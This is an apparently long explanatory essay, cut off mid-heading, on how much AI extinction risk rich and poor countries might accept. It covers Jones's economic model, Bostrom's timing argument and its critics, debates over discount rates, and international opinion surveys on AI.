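The constant *ū* makes life better than death. Jones sets it so that *v*, the value of a life-year, equals 6 at today's American consumption (*c* = 1). When γ is 1 (log utility), every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, without limit. When γ is 2 or more, well-being can never rise above *ū*. The value of a life-year is 6 + log *c* for γ = 1 and 7*c* − 1 for γ = 2, so it rises much faster with consumption when γ is 2. People who are already comfortable gain little from consuming more and would lose a lot by dying.

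With growth of 10 percent and a yearly risk of 1 percent, the rule tells society to continue until *v* reaches 10.

| Curvature γ | Years of AI use | Rise in consumption | Total chance of extinction accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log utility) | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

Under log utility, then, society should accept a one-in-three chance of ending humanity in return for enormous wealth. But if the yearly risk is 2 percent instead of 1, the stopping point is *v* = 5. Americans are already past that, so they should not start at all, whichever curvature is right. Under log utility, they should therefore run AI for 40 years if the yearly risk is 1 percent and not at all if it is 2 percent, and nobody can currently tell those two risks apart.

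Jones also built a more detailed model in which society decides once whether to adopt AI. Adopting it might kill everyone immediately. If it doesn't, consumption either grows by 10 percent a year instead of 2 or becomes infinite at once. AI may also halve the yearly death rate from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, which would double life expectancy to 200 years. The table gives the resulting cutoffs, which are the highest one-time risks of extinction that society would accept.

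| Curvature γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, deaths halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, deaths halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

For γ = 2, infinite wealth raises the cutoff by about two percentage points, while longer life raises it by 24 points. Longer life has the larger effect because extra consumption has sharply diminishing returns, whereas a year of life gained from medicine is the same kind of good as a year lost to extinction.

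If AI halved the death rate but did not affect growth, the future in Jones's model would be worth a third more, so a country would break even at a 25 percent risk of extinction. This calculation does not depend on consumption, so a rich country and a poor one with the same death rate would accept the same risk for the same medical gain. Any difference in their cutoffs must come from how much they value growth.

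### The same rule in poorer countries

In *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from Stanford's economic policy institute (SIEPR), Jones explains his remark about poor countries by saying that an extra thousand dollars means more to a poor person than to a rich one. The figures below come from a new calculation, not from Jones. It applies his rule, with log utility and 10 percent growth, to countries at a tenth and a fiftieth of American consumption.

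| Consumption per person | Value of a life-year, *v* | Highest acceptable yearly risk | Years of AI use if the yearly risk is 2% | Total risk accepted in that time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $40,000 (United States) | 6.0 | 1.7% | 0 | 0% |
| $4,000 | 3.7 | 2.7% | 13 | 23% |
| $800 | 2.1 | 4.8% | 29 | 44% |

At a yearly risk of 2 percent, Americans would refuse to start, while the two poorer countries would continue until they reached 37 percent of today's American consumption. In the model with a single decision, the cutoffs are 36, 46 and 56 percent. If these numbers were right, poor countries would want to take a wide range of risks that rich ones would not.

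The thousand-dollar explanation does not account for this gap, because AI growth does not give everyone the same sum. A 10% gain is $4,000 a year for the average American and $80 for someone who lives on $800, and under log utility both gains add the same amount of well-being. The gap arises entirely because the calculation assigns less well-being to a year of life on $800, so the poor have less to lose. The results depend on that premise, so any doubt about it applies to them too.

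The table also assumes that AI makes every country grow by 10 percent a year. In this model, the acceptable risk is proportional to the growth a country actually gets, so poverty raises a country's tolerance for risk only if the benefits reach it. A country with a fiftieth of American consumption would need growth of at least 3.5 percent a year from AI to accept as much risk as a United States that got 10 percent. With the IMF's estimate for sub-Saharan Africa, roughly 0.4 percent a year, the highest risk such a country would accept falls to 0.2 percent, far below the American figure.

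### Where the model breaks down

Log utility implies that any risk short of certain extinction is worth taking for infinite consumption. Jones calls this "unappealing" and finds another version more convincing. With γ = 2, his results for the United States look more sensible, but the formula cannot be applied to poor countries.

The value of a life-year is then 7*c* − 1, which reaches zero at a seventh of American consumption, or about $5,700 a year, and is negative below that. Taken literally, this means people on $4,000 a year would be better off dead and should welcome extinction even if they got nothing for it. The problem starts at about $11,400 a year, below which a life-year is worth less than the consumption it contains. Jones himself notes that this makes no sense, since anyone would give up that consumption to have the life-year. Higher curvature makes the problem worse.

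The absurd result comes from calibrating *ū* on Americans and then applying the same utility curve to much poorer people. Log utility gives usable numbers mainly because it falls so gradually as consumption falls. An estimate for poor countries needs evidence about how people there value their own lives.

### How the value of life changes with income

Economists summarize that evidence with an income elasticity, the percentage by which the value of a statistical life rises when income rises by 1 percent. If the elasticity is exactly 1, people with a tenth of the income put a tenth of the dollar value on a life. A life-year is then worth six years of consumption everywhere, and every country accepts the same maximum yearly risk, 1.7 percent. Poor countries accept more risk than rich ones if the elasticity is above 1, and less if it is below 1.

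Viscusi and Masterman (2017), in *Income Elasticities and Global Values of a Statistical Life*, pooled 953 estimates from studies of how much extra pay workers get for dangerous jobs. They found that the value of a statistical life has an income elasticity of 0.5 to 0.7 within the United States and just above 1.0 elsewhere. They also published an average value for each income group, from $107,000 in low-income countries to $6.4 million in high-income ones. They calculated these averages by scaling an American value of $9.6 million by income with an elasticity of 1.0, so the averages are not independent evidence of proportionality. Their foreign estimates cover 13 countries, none of them low-income; the poorest are India and Pakistan.

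Surveys that ask people what they would pay for safety give similar results. Masterman and Viscusi (2018), in *The Income Elasticity of Global Values of a Statistical Life*, estimate an average income elasticity between 0.94 and 1.05, or between 0.65 and 0.80 after controlling for other differences. They estimate about 1.0 for lower-income countries and 0.55 for richer ones.

The largest and most recent analysis, the OECD's *Potential VSL adjustment factors*, uses 3,870 estimates from 49 countries. Most of its results are at or slightly above 1, but those for low- and middle-income countries range from 1.16 to 2.14, which would restore part of the gap. The OECD found that results within income groups varied too much to settle on a figure for each group.

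The next calculation, also new, uses these elasticities to find the highest acceptable yearly risk. It keeps Jones's 10 percent growth and his value of 6 for the United States.

| Consumption per person | Elasticity 0.8 | Elasticity 1.0 | Elasticity 1.1 | Log utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $40,000 | 1.7% | 1.7% | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| $4,000 | 1.1% | 1.7% | 2.1% | 2.7% |
| $800 | 0.8% | 1.7% | 2.5% | 4.8% |

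The overall elasticity estimates of 1.0 to 1.1 suggest a small gap or none. Log utility implies a higher elasticity, from about 1.2 at American consumption to 1.5 at a fiftieth of it. These values are above most of the OECD's overall results but within its range for poorer countries, so the wide gap in the last column remains possible. Curvature of 2 implies an elasticity of 2.2 in the United States, where the measured figure is 0.5 to 0.7. That curvature may describe how people feel about financial risk, but it poorly predicts how they trade money for safety.

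The calculation relies on scarce studies of people in the poorest countries, who matter most for the comparison. Workers there may take dangerous jobs because they have no others, or because nobody told them of the danger. A worker's decision about a 1-in-10,000 risk may also be a poor guide to a government's decision about a 1-in-50 risk to everyone.

In the slides *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025), an American would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1 percent chance of death. If the value of life is proportional to income, someone with a fiftieth of the income would pay $2,000. The two would accept the same risk for the same percentage growth, but the American could offer far more money to reduce it, which makes a side payment conceivable. Countries can also spend money on making AI safer instead of just accepting or refusing the risk. In Jones's simulations,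 the best level of such spending averages about 8 percent of GDP, even for people who care only about themselves.

### A cutoff of 0.28 percent

Growiec and Prettner (2026) used a similar method in *The Economics of p(doom)* and reached a much more cautious answer. They assume that AI raises growth to 30 percent a year, and they discount the future at 3 percent. With a curvature of 1.5, which they consider realistic, society should accept a one-time extinction risk of at most 0.28 percent. The cutoff is 45 percent with log utility and about 0.001 percent with a curvature of 2.

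Most of the difference between these results and Jones's comes from the value of a year of life. Growiec and Prettner derive that value by setting utility to zero at a subsistence level of consumption and measuring today's consumption in multiples of it, rather than by using evidence from wages or surveys. Their published cutoffs imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times subsistence. At a curvature of 1.5, this makes a year of life worth roughly 430 years of consumption, compared with Jones's 6. Using 6 in their calculation and changing nothing else raises the cutoff from 0.28 percent to about 16 percent.

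So the lower figure should not be quoted as what economics recommends, and neither should the higher one, since 30 percent growth is itself an extravagant assumption.

The curvature of utility, γ, also matters more than income. In Jones's single-decision model, raising γ from 1.01 to 2 lowers the cutoff from 35 percent to 4.9 percent. Under log utility, reducing consumption to a fiftieth raises the cutoff only from 36 percent to 56 percent. Two Americans with different attitudes to risk could easily disagree more than an American and a Malawian with the same attitude. In the SIEPR article, Jones worries that the entrepreneurs who build AI may tolerate more risk than the average person, and Growiec and Prettner raise the same concern about political leaders. A country's choice may depend more on the risk tolerance of a few people than on the income of its population.

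### Priority to the worst off

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose earlier work helped to make human extinction a subject of academic research, has made a different case for going ahead. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts mainly years of life instead of consumption, and considers only people who are alive today. They have about 40 years left on average. He supposes that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching it with an extinction risk of *x* then lengthens the average life if

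(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any risk below about 97 percent. If AI added only 20 years, the same formula would give 33 percent.

These figures compare launching immediately with never launching. When waiting makes AI safer, Bostrom often recommends a pause, typically of months or a few years, preferably once the system exists and researchers can test it. He compares the decision to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease.

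Bostrom then argues that people who are old, sick or poor should want the operation soonest, because they have less to lose and more to gain. The old and sick may also not live long enough to benefit from a safer launch later. Many theories of fairness give extra weight to benefits for the worst off, and he argues that on such a view the launch should come earlier than if everyone's interests counted equally. He finds that people in rich countries have more years of life left than people in poor countries, although poor countries' younger populations narrow the gap. He uses this to answer the objection that poor countries can wait because their populations are young.

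How much poverty matters here depends on how much people stand to gain. If someone's present life is only half as good as the life AI would bring, the 97 percent cutoff rises only to nearly 99 percent. With just 20 extra years at stake, the same difference in quality of life raises the cutoff from 33 to 67 percent. Poor people would therefore have a distinctive reason to accept more risk mainly when the benefits are modest, and only if they receive them. Bostrom notes that citizens of the country leading AI development might gain more than others, but he leaves this out of his analysis. For a Nigerian or a Bangladeshi, it may be the most important consideration. If rejuvenation treatments reached only rich patients, the poor would bear the danger and get nothing in return, and giving priority to the worst off would be a reason to hold back.

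Bostrom also discusses what he calls the "full cup" view, on which people who reach about seventy have had a full life and lose little by dying. A child would then risk far more than a 75-year-old in an early launch, so fairness would favor a later one. He rejects the view, partly because more than two thirds of hospital patients over 80 in one study would give up no more than a month of their remaining year for excellent health. This is good evidence that old people value their lives, but it does not show that their extra centuries outweigh a child's first seventy years. The full cup objection to an early launch is strongest in countries where many people are young and many die early.

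The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström was appalled by the paper. In *Full speed ahead!*, he objects that it leaves out future generations, who were central to Bostrom's earlier work, and that Bostrom calculates what would be good for people without asking what they want. He thinks most people would flatly refuse a large risk of everyone's death in exchange for living to 1,000. He offers no survey to support this, but Bostrom does not show the opposite either, and acknowledges that people's stated preferences may differ from their interests as he calculates them.

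Häggström's remaining objection is that nobody should launch superintelligence without the informed agreement of a solid majority of the world's population. Most people live in developing countries, so this condition would give them a say that neither economic model provides. Jones's formula represents a poor country by a value of *c*, which someone else can use to conclude that the country would accept the gamble. Barbados and the Democratic Republic of the Congo asked at the UN to help write the rules, and even a generous calculation made on their behalf would not give them that role.

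Bostrom says that his analysis alone supports no particular policy. Häggström regards this as a way to avoid responsibility for the argument's implications. That criticism seems too harsh, since Bostrom states the limits of his analysis openly, but a government that wanted to go ahead could easily quote the 97 percent figure and leave out the limits.

### When everyone dies at once

Jones's model treats a 10 percent chance of human extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10 percent of the population, because each person's chance of dying is the same in both cases. Many people think extinction is worse. Jones acknowledges that his model omits this important consideration and that including it could justify lower cutoffs.

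*The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) explains one way in which a person's own yearly risk of death, *m*, differs from the yearly risk of extinction, *M*. Someone who cares only about themselves discounts the future at *m* + *M* and has no reason to distinguish the two risks. Someone who cares as much about their descendants as about themselves discounts it at *m* + *M* − *b*, where *b* is the birth rate. New family members can replace those who die, but not after extinction, so if births and deaths balance, only *M* is left.

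This reasoning weakens Jones's most permissive result. Halving the death rate raised the cutoff for γ = 2 from 4.9 to 29 percent, but he held the birth rate constant, so longer lives also meant a larger population. If people responded by having fewer children, keeping the population on its old path, total life-years would not change and the cutoff in his formula would fall back to 4.9 percent. People alive today would still gain the extra century of life. Whether that justifies a one-in-four risk depends on whether a year added to an existing life counts for more than a year in the life of someone not yet born. Häggström's disagreement with Bostrom's paper is over the same question.

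Counting extinction as a separate loss would also bring rich and poor countries closer together. Suppose that people at every income level cared about humanity's survival as much as the average American in Jones's model cares about staying alive. Under log utility, this adds 6 to the value of a life-year in every country. The highest acceptable yearly risk falls to 0.8 percent in the United States, 1.0 percent in a country with a tenth of American consumption, and 1.2 percent in a country with a fiftieth. The poorest country would then accept about one and a half times the American risk, rather than almost three times. Because this concern for humanity's survival would not depend on income, the more weight it carries, the less national income affects how much risk a country would accept.

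## How discount rates change the risk a country accepts

In the simplest version of Jones's model, all the growth and all the danger arrive at once, so how much a society cares about the future doesn't affect the risk it accepts. In reality, a country might enjoy decades of faster growth before a catastrophe that wipes out centuries nobody alive today would see, so the risk it accepts depends partly on how heavily it discounts the future. In Jones's more detailed model, fast growth lowers the extinction risk a country accepts, even though fast-growing poor countries tend to have higher discount rates than rich ones, which would seem to raise it.

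### The Ramsey rule

Economists usually calculate the rate with a formula named after the British mathematician Frank Ramsey:

*r* = ρ + η*g*.

The first term, ρ, is pure time preference, which gives welfare less weight simply because it comes later. In the second term, η*g*, *g* is the growth rate of consumption per person and η is the curvature that Jones calls γ. If η is 1, an extra dollar does half as much good for someone twice as rich. So η*g* discounts future gains because the people who receive them will be richer, not because the gains come later.

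The Cambridge economist Partha Dasgupta (2006) separates the ethical choice of how to weigh future people's well-being against our own from the choice of how to weigh the well-being of different people regardless of when they live.

Suppose two countries both have ρ = 1 percent and η = 1.5. One grows at 6 percent a year, so it discounts at 10 percent. The other grows at 1 percent and discounts at 2.5 percent. With continuous compounding, a loss of 100 in thirty years is worth about 5 today to the first country and 47 to the second. The first country cares just as much about its grandchildren, but it discounts their losses more because it expects them to be about six times as rich as people are now.

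### Stern and Nordhaus

These numbers were central to a famous dispute over climate policy. In 2006 the British government published the Stern Review, a study of the economics of climate change led by Nicholas Stern. Stern saw no good reason to value later generations' welfare less than our own, except that they might never exist. To allow for this, he set ρ at 0.1 percent, which implies an almost 10 percent chance of extinction per century. With η = 1 and growth of 1.3 percent, his discount rate was 1.4 percent. He recommended cutting greenhouse gas emissions by about 3 percent a year relative to business as usual, starting almost immediately.

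The economist William Nordhaus (2006), in *The "Stern Review" on the Economics of Climate Change*, argued that the Stern Review's conclusions depended on an extreme assumption about discounting. He preferred a "climate-policy ramp", with modest emissions cuts at first and sharp ones later, because a growing economy has better uses for its money in the meantime. Later versions of his climate model used ρ = 1.5 percent, η = 2 and growth of about 2 percent, which gives a discount rate of 5.5 percent. A century from now, $100 of damage is worth about $25 today at Stern's rate and less than 50 cents at Nordhaus's.

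Nordhaus pointed out that in one of the Stern Review's severe scenarios, the world would on average lose less than 1 percent of its output in 2050. The loss would grow to 2.9 percent by 2100 and reach 13.8 percent only by 2200. Yet the Review reported the damage as equivalent to losing 14.4 percent of consumption every year, starting now, because its low discount rate gave so much weight to the distant future. Nordhaus then imagined a climatic "wrinkle" that would cost 0.01 percent of output every year from 2200 onward. By his calculation, Stern's assumptions would justify spending 15 percent of a year's world consumption, about $7 trillion, to remove it. A simpler calculation with Stern's ρ and η gives about 8 percent. Nordhaus's later values would justify spending only about $150 million.

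Pure time preference (ρ) accounts for only 1.4 of the 4.1 percentage points between the two rates, and the rest comes from η and growth. The disagreement is therefore only partly about whether future generations matter as much as we do, although people often describe it that way. Someone who agreed with Stern that ρ should be 0.1 percent could still reach a discount rate of 5.5 percent by choosing η = 2.7 and growth of 2 percent. Nordhaus made the related point that a model with a lower ρ needs a higher η to match the returns people actually earn on capital.

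The case for delaying spending on climate change does not apply to extinction. A society that invests the money now can use the returns to repair climate damage or compensate the victims later, but after extinction there would be nobody to compensate.

### The rates governments use

Britain's official discount rate is 3.5 percent. Freeman and Groom's *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (2026), commissioned by HM Treasury, breaks this down into 0.5 percent for pure time preference, 2 percent for growth (with η = 1) and 1 percent for catastrophic risk. The Treasury lowers the total to 3 percent for years 31 to 75 and 2.5 percent after that. In 2017, American agencies used rates of 3 and 7 percent. The Council of Economic Advisers (2017) explained that the 3 percent rate reflected how savers discount future consumption, and the 7 percent rate reflected what private investment would have earned.

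Development banks generally use higher rates. World Bank guidance from 2016 suggests 6 percent for developing countries. Since 2017 the Asian Development Bank has looked for a return of at least 9 percent on most projects, down from as much as 12 percent. The table shows how much these rates, compounded annually, reduce the present value of a loss thirty years away.

| Discount rate | Where it applies | Value today of a loss of 100 in thirty years |
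|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | British health benefits | 64 |
| 3% | United States, lower rate in 2017 | 41 |
| 3.5% | Britain, most projects | 36 |
| 6% | World Bank guidance | 17 |
| 7% | United States, higher rate in 2017 | 13 |
| 9% | Asian Development Bank, most projects | 8 |

This table does not rank institutions by how much they care about the future. A development bank uses a 9 percent rate largely because capital is scarce in poor countries and could earn a high return elsewhere. The two American rates came from the same government, yet they differ by more than the British and World Bank rates do.

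Britain's lower discount rate for health is more relevant to extinction. It leaves out the growth term because a year of life does not become less valuable when people get richer. Freeman and Groom would drop this special rate and instead let the money value of health rise by about 2 percent a year, which gives almost the same result. They would also use a 1.5 percent rate for projects that protect society from disasters, such as preparing for pandemics or preventing the largest terrorist attacks, because these projects pay off most when society is doing badly and needs the money most. Preventing an AI catastrophe would be such a project. For the largest decisions, they advise the Treasury not to rely too heavily on any standard discount rate and to analyze the effects on welfare directly.

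The 1 percent included in the discount rate for catastrophic risk would be a problem in a decision about AI. If a government counts the chance of an AI catastrophe in its discount rate, it places less value on the future, so the danger becomes a reason to do less to prevent it.

### Fast growth as a reason for caution

Jones's more detailed model, in which society decides once whether to adopt a possibly fatal AI, keeps growth and time preference apart. Suppose that the prize is infinite consumption and that AI has no effect on ordinary death rates. The highest acceptable risk of extinction is then

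δ* = 1 / (1 + (γ − 1)*v*) × 1 / (1 + (γ − 1)*g₀*/*D*).

Here *v* is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, and *g₀* is how fast consumption would grow without AI. *D* is the effective discount rate, which is pure time preference plus the death rate minus the birth rate. Unlike the Ramsey rate, it has no growth term.

With γ = 2 and *v* = 6, the equation simplifies to δ* = 1/7 × *D*/(*D* + *g₀*). The 7.1 percent in the table below is Jones's published figure, and the other figures come from putting different values into his equation.

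| Effective discount rate, *D* | Cutoff if growth without AI is 2% | Cutoff if growth without AI is 6% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.8% | 2.0% |
| 2% | 7.1% | 3.6% |
| 5% | 10.2% | 6.5% |

On the model's scale of well-being, Americans today are at 6 and the maximum is 7. AI would immediately raise survivors to 7, but ordinary growth would bring people closer to 7 every year anyway. The gain from AI therefore starts at one seventh of the maximum and shrinks over time, while extinction would permanently eliminate all well-being. A society that discounts the future more heavily gives less weight to that permanent loss and accepts more risk, though never more than one in seven.

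Faster growth without AI lowers the cutoff for acceptable risk because the country has less to gain from AI. A country that will soon be rich anyway has little reason to risk its existence to become rich immediately. At 2 percent growth, the distance to the maximum halves every 35 years, and at 6 percent it halves every 12 years.

Extra money matters less to richer people, so fast growth makes a future loss of income look smaller but makes the loss of everyone's life look larger relative to the extra income from AI. If the two countries that discounted at 10 and 2.5 percent keep their curvature of 1.5 and both have an effective discount rate of 2 percent, the fast-growing country should accept a risk of up to 10 percent and the slow-growing one up to 20 percent. Mistakenly using the Ramsey rates in the equation would nearly erase this difference, giving cutoffs of 19 and 21 percent.

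The result does not require growth to stay at 6 percent forever, which no country achieves. If growth fell to 2 percent after thirty years, the cutoff in the table would rise only from 3.6 to 3.9 percent. The result also holds under log utility, where extra income never stops mattering. With log utility, if AI raised growth to 10 percent, the cutoff would be 36 percent for a country growing at 2 percent and 18 percent for one growing at 6 percent.

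On this reasoning, a fast-growing country such as India should be more careful than a stagnant one at the same income. India's government might reply that the country's growth depends on AI. If so, 6 percent is the wrong figure for *g₀*, and negotiators would need to know how much growth India could keep with existing AI systems.

### When patience favors the gamble

If *D* falls to zero, the cutoff does too, because no gain is worth risking an endless future. Jones found that this reverses when AI also saves lives. He cut the death rate from 1 to 0.5 percent and, to give the future more weight, lowered ρ minus the birth rate from 1 percent to −0.45 percent.

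| Curvature γ = 2, infinite consumption | Baseline discounting | Less discounting |
|---|---|---|
| Death rate unchanged | 7.1% | 3.1% |
| Death rate halved | 30.4% | 91.2% |

With less discounting, the effective rate is 0.55 percent without AI and 0.05 percent with it. A constant stream of well-being is worth its annual value divided by the discount rate, so the future with AI is worth at least eleven times as much as the future without it. A society that maximizes expected value on this basis would accept a ten-in-eleven chance of losing everything, even if AI did not raise consumption.

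Most of the extra value comes from extra people, because Jones holds the birth rate constant when the death rate falls. For example, if ρ were 0.55 percent and the birth rate 1 percent, the population would be stable without AI and would grow by 0.5 percent a year forever with it. Jones also tries a version with a fixed number of births each year. Doubling life expectancy then only doubles the population, and the cutoff is 50 percent. With no extra people at all, the cutoff would return to 3.1 percent.

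A more patient country can also accept more risk even if AI brings no medical benefit. With log utility and AI growth of 10 percent, lowering the effective discount rate from 5 to 1 percent raises the cutoff for acceptable risk from 20 to 50 percent, because the gains from faster growth keep accumulating. So a negotiator cannot tell from a country's patience alone whether it will be cautious. Its caution also depends on whether its government hopes for money or longer lives, and whether it thinks more money eventually stops helping.

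### Whose impatience counts

A government that discounts the harm from extinction is discounting other countries' descendants as well as its own, and those countries never gave it permission to do so. A poor country might ask others to respect its discount rate as they respect its other economic choices, since its government answers to people who need food and medicine now. Nobody overrules that government when it builds a cheap bridge instead of a durable one, but in that case the country's own citizens are the ones harmed if the bridge falls down.

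This objection is strong against pure time preference but much weaker against the growth term. A minister in Bangladesh can argue that today's poor should come first because they are poor and later generations will probably be richer. That argument is about inequality, a concern that Stern's own formula also reflects. Nordhaus lists an even stronger version, inspired by the philosopher John Rawls, in which society should do the best it can for its poorest generation. If incomes keep rising, that is the present generation, which should therefore consume more now. Another view on Nordhaus's list is that society should make the worst possible path as bearable as possible, which favors caution. None of these views gives people less weight because they are born later.

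High interest rates do not reveal what a country's people want for their descendants. *Discounting Nordhaus* argues that a planner who takes preferences from market returns adopts the preferences of those who own capital. Most people in a poor country own very little of it. *Ethics of the Discount Rate in the Stern Review* (2007) treats comparisons with market returns as important but of limited moral authority. Surveys can measure patience more directly, but willingness to wait for a larger sum of money is not a judgment about how much unborn strangers matter.

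Rich countries have no better right to impose their impatience on others. An American government rushing to stay ahead of China would put the same future generations at risk. Patient countries don't reliably protect future generations either, since the most patient society in Jones's model would accept a 91 percent risk.

When an agreement involves payments, negotiators can use the difference in discount rates without settling which rate is right. A payment of 100 due in ten years is worth 37 today to a country that discounts at 10 percent and 78 to one that discounts at 2.5 percent. If the country with the lower rate is paying, both gain by replacing the later payment with, say, 55 now. But a country that has already been paid has less reason to keep its promise.

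### If the danger is only years away

Discounting makes much less difference over short periods. The two countries value a loss of 100 thirty years away at 5 and 47, an almost tenfold difference, but they value the same loss five years away at 61 and 88. An impatient government would therefore have trouble dismissing a danger it expected within its own term.

Even so, an early catastrophe would destroy a long future, and people would disagree about how much of that future to count. Although the danger arrives immediately in Jones's equation, the cutoff still doubles when the effective discount rate rises from 1 to 5 percent. At 1 percent, the next thirty years make up only 26 percent of the value of a constant stream of well-being. At 5 percent, they make up 78 percent, most of which would go to people already alive. Two governments might therefore both fear an early catastrophe, one mainly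 for the sake of its current citizens and the other mainly for the sake of their descendants.

Countries are likely to disagree most about systems that bring benefits now and danger later, as could happen if people gradually hand control of the economy to AI. A country with a pure time preference of 1 percent a year gives harm to people thirty years from now 74 percent of the weight it gives the same harm today, while a country with a rate of 5 percent gives it only 22 percent.

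A short delay is easier to agree on. Jones's model, assuming γ = 2 and that AI would make consumption infinite, gives a rough estimate of how much safer AI must become to justify waiting a year. If AI would not change the death rate, the wait is worthwhile when it lowers the chance of extinction by about 0.1 percentage points at an effective discount rate of 1 percent, 0.3 points at 2 percent, and 0.7 points at 5 percent. If AI would halve the death rate, waiting leads to more deaths, and the required reductions rise to about 0.6, 0.7 and 1.1 points at the same discount rates. Patient and impatient governments could both accept a year's pause that lowered the chance of extinction by one or two percentage points, even if they would never agree on how much risk to take in the end.

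## What surveys show about national tolerance for AI risk

Economists can calculate how much extinction risk a Nigerian or an American ought to accept, but they do so without asking people. Pollsters have asked people about AI in dozens of countries, and they mostly find more hope in poorer countries and more worry in richer ones. These answers don't show how much risk people would accept, because someone can expect AI to improve society and still refuse a 1 percent chance of catastrophe. Most surveys don't include a question about that choice.

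### Hopeful and worried countries

The British research firm Public First polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries for a June 2026 report. One question was whether AI would make society better or worse. According to GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern*, Nigerians gave the most positive answers on balance, followed by people in Vietnam, India and Brazil. Americans and Canadians gave the most negative answers, followed by people in France, Britain and Germany. *People around the world see a winner on AI* (Dahlkamp, 2026) reports that 31 percent of Americans expected AI to make society better and 40 percent expected it to make society worse.

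In early 2025, the Pew Research Center, an American polling organization, asked people about their feelings on AI rather than their forecasts. It asked adults in 25 countries, 5,023 in the United States and 28,333 elsewhere, whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The table shows their answers, reported in *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025), alongside Public First's ranking. The last column is 100% minus the sum of the three answers.

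| Country | AI's effect on society (Public First, 2026) | Mainly concerned (Pew, 2025) | Mainly excited (Pew, 2025) | No answer (Pew, 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | Most positive of 15 | 24% | 20% | 20% |
| India | Third most positive | 19% | 16% | 26% |
| Brazil | Fourth most positive | 48% | 10% | 5% |
| Germany | Among the five most negative | 29% | 17% | 1% |
| Britain | Among the five most negative | 39% | 13% | 2% |
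| France | Among the five most negative | 35% | 15% | 1% |
| Canada | Among the two most negative | 45% | 9% | 1% |
| United States | Among the two most negative | 50% | 10% | 2% |
| South Korea | Not surveyed | 16% | 22% | 1% |

Brazil is one of the most hopeful countries in one survey and one of the most worried in Pew's. The year between the surveys does not explain the difference, because Pew repeated its question in 2026 and found 52 percent of Brazilians mainly concerned, the same share as in the United States. Brazilians may expect AI to do more good than harm and still dislike how it is entering their lives.

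South Korea is a rich country with little of this general worry, but South Koreans do have specific fears. In Pew's 2026 survey, 76 percent expected AI to destroy more jobs than it created, and 54 percent expected it to widen the gap between rich and poor, according to the Russian news agency АПН's *Люди по всему миру рассказали, чего они ожидают от ИИ* (2026).

That survey covered more than 50,000 people in 37 countries between February and June (The News International, *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?*, 2026). Concern was again most widespread in high-income countries (Lippert, *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*, 2026). Mainly excited people outnumbered mainly concerned ones in Ghana, Nigeria, Israel, South Korea and Bangladesh. But only 10 percent of Bangladeshis were mainly excited and even fewer were mainly concerned, so at least four fifths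 had mixed feelings or gave no answer. This is weak evidence of enthusiasm in Bangladesh, whose government has pressed hard for access to AI.

In every country in the survey, more people expected AI to widen the gap between rich and poor than to narrow it. Even among Pakistanis, who were the most hopeful, only 24 percent thought the gap would narrow. Many people in poorer countries therefore seem to want AI without expecting an equal share of its benefits. Their governments' demands for technology and access address a worry their citizens already have.

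Gallup's 2026 survey with Microsoft, also in 37 countries, found more positive than negative feelings about AI everywhere except the United States, Egypt and Palestine (Gault, 2026, *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*). *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) reports high levels of worry in Western countries. Diego-Rosell told Gault that the Netherlands, Canada, Britain, New Zealand, Ireland and Malta all ranked near the top for worry, which he called "a uniquely Western phenomenon", though Egypt and Palestine do not fit that description. He suggests that people who already live with a lot of stress may bring some of it to their answers about AI. If so, the surveys partly measure how people's lives are going in general.

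### Hope, trust and worry

The University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG ran the survey with the widest coverage, questioning 48,340 adults in 47 countries online between November 2024 and January 2025. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports that 57 percent of people in emerging economies were willing to trust AI systems, compared with 39 percent in advanced economies. Half of those in emerging economies thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks. In advanced economies, 38 percent thought so and 37 percent thought the risks outweighed the benefits. Among advanced economies, trust and acceptance were comparatively high in Israel, Norway, Singapore, Switzerland and Latvia.

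Across all the countries, 68 percent of respondents were optimistic about AI and 61 percent were worried about it, so at least 29 percent were both. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, shows both feelings growing. In polling by the market research firm Ipsos, the share of people who saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI products rose from 55 percent in 2024 to 59 percent in 2025. The share who said these products made them nervous also rose, to 52 percent. In India, nervousness rose by 14 percentage points in a year, more than anywhere else, while excitement rose by two.

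None of these answers measures how much danger a person would accept. Gillespie and colleagues measured trust as willingness to rely on an AI system's output and share information with it. A Nigerian student who trusts a chatbot to explain calculus has expressed no view about a system that might escape human control. Optimism is more relevant, but people can be optimistic for different reasons, and the difference matters in a negotiation. One person may think the gains are large enough to justify a real danger, while another thinks the danger is imaginary. Good evidence of a 3 percent chance of catastrophe might make the second person cautious, but the first has already allowed for such a risk.

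Worry about AI is just as ambiguous, because people worry about different things. Respondents to the Public First poll feared job losses, loss of human control over advanced systems, and misuse by bad actors. An Australian who expects to lose an office job to AI may want to slow AI down without expecting a catastrophe. Neither a limit on the most dangerous systems nor a treaty that let existing systems spread would do much to protect that person's job.

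### Who answers the questions

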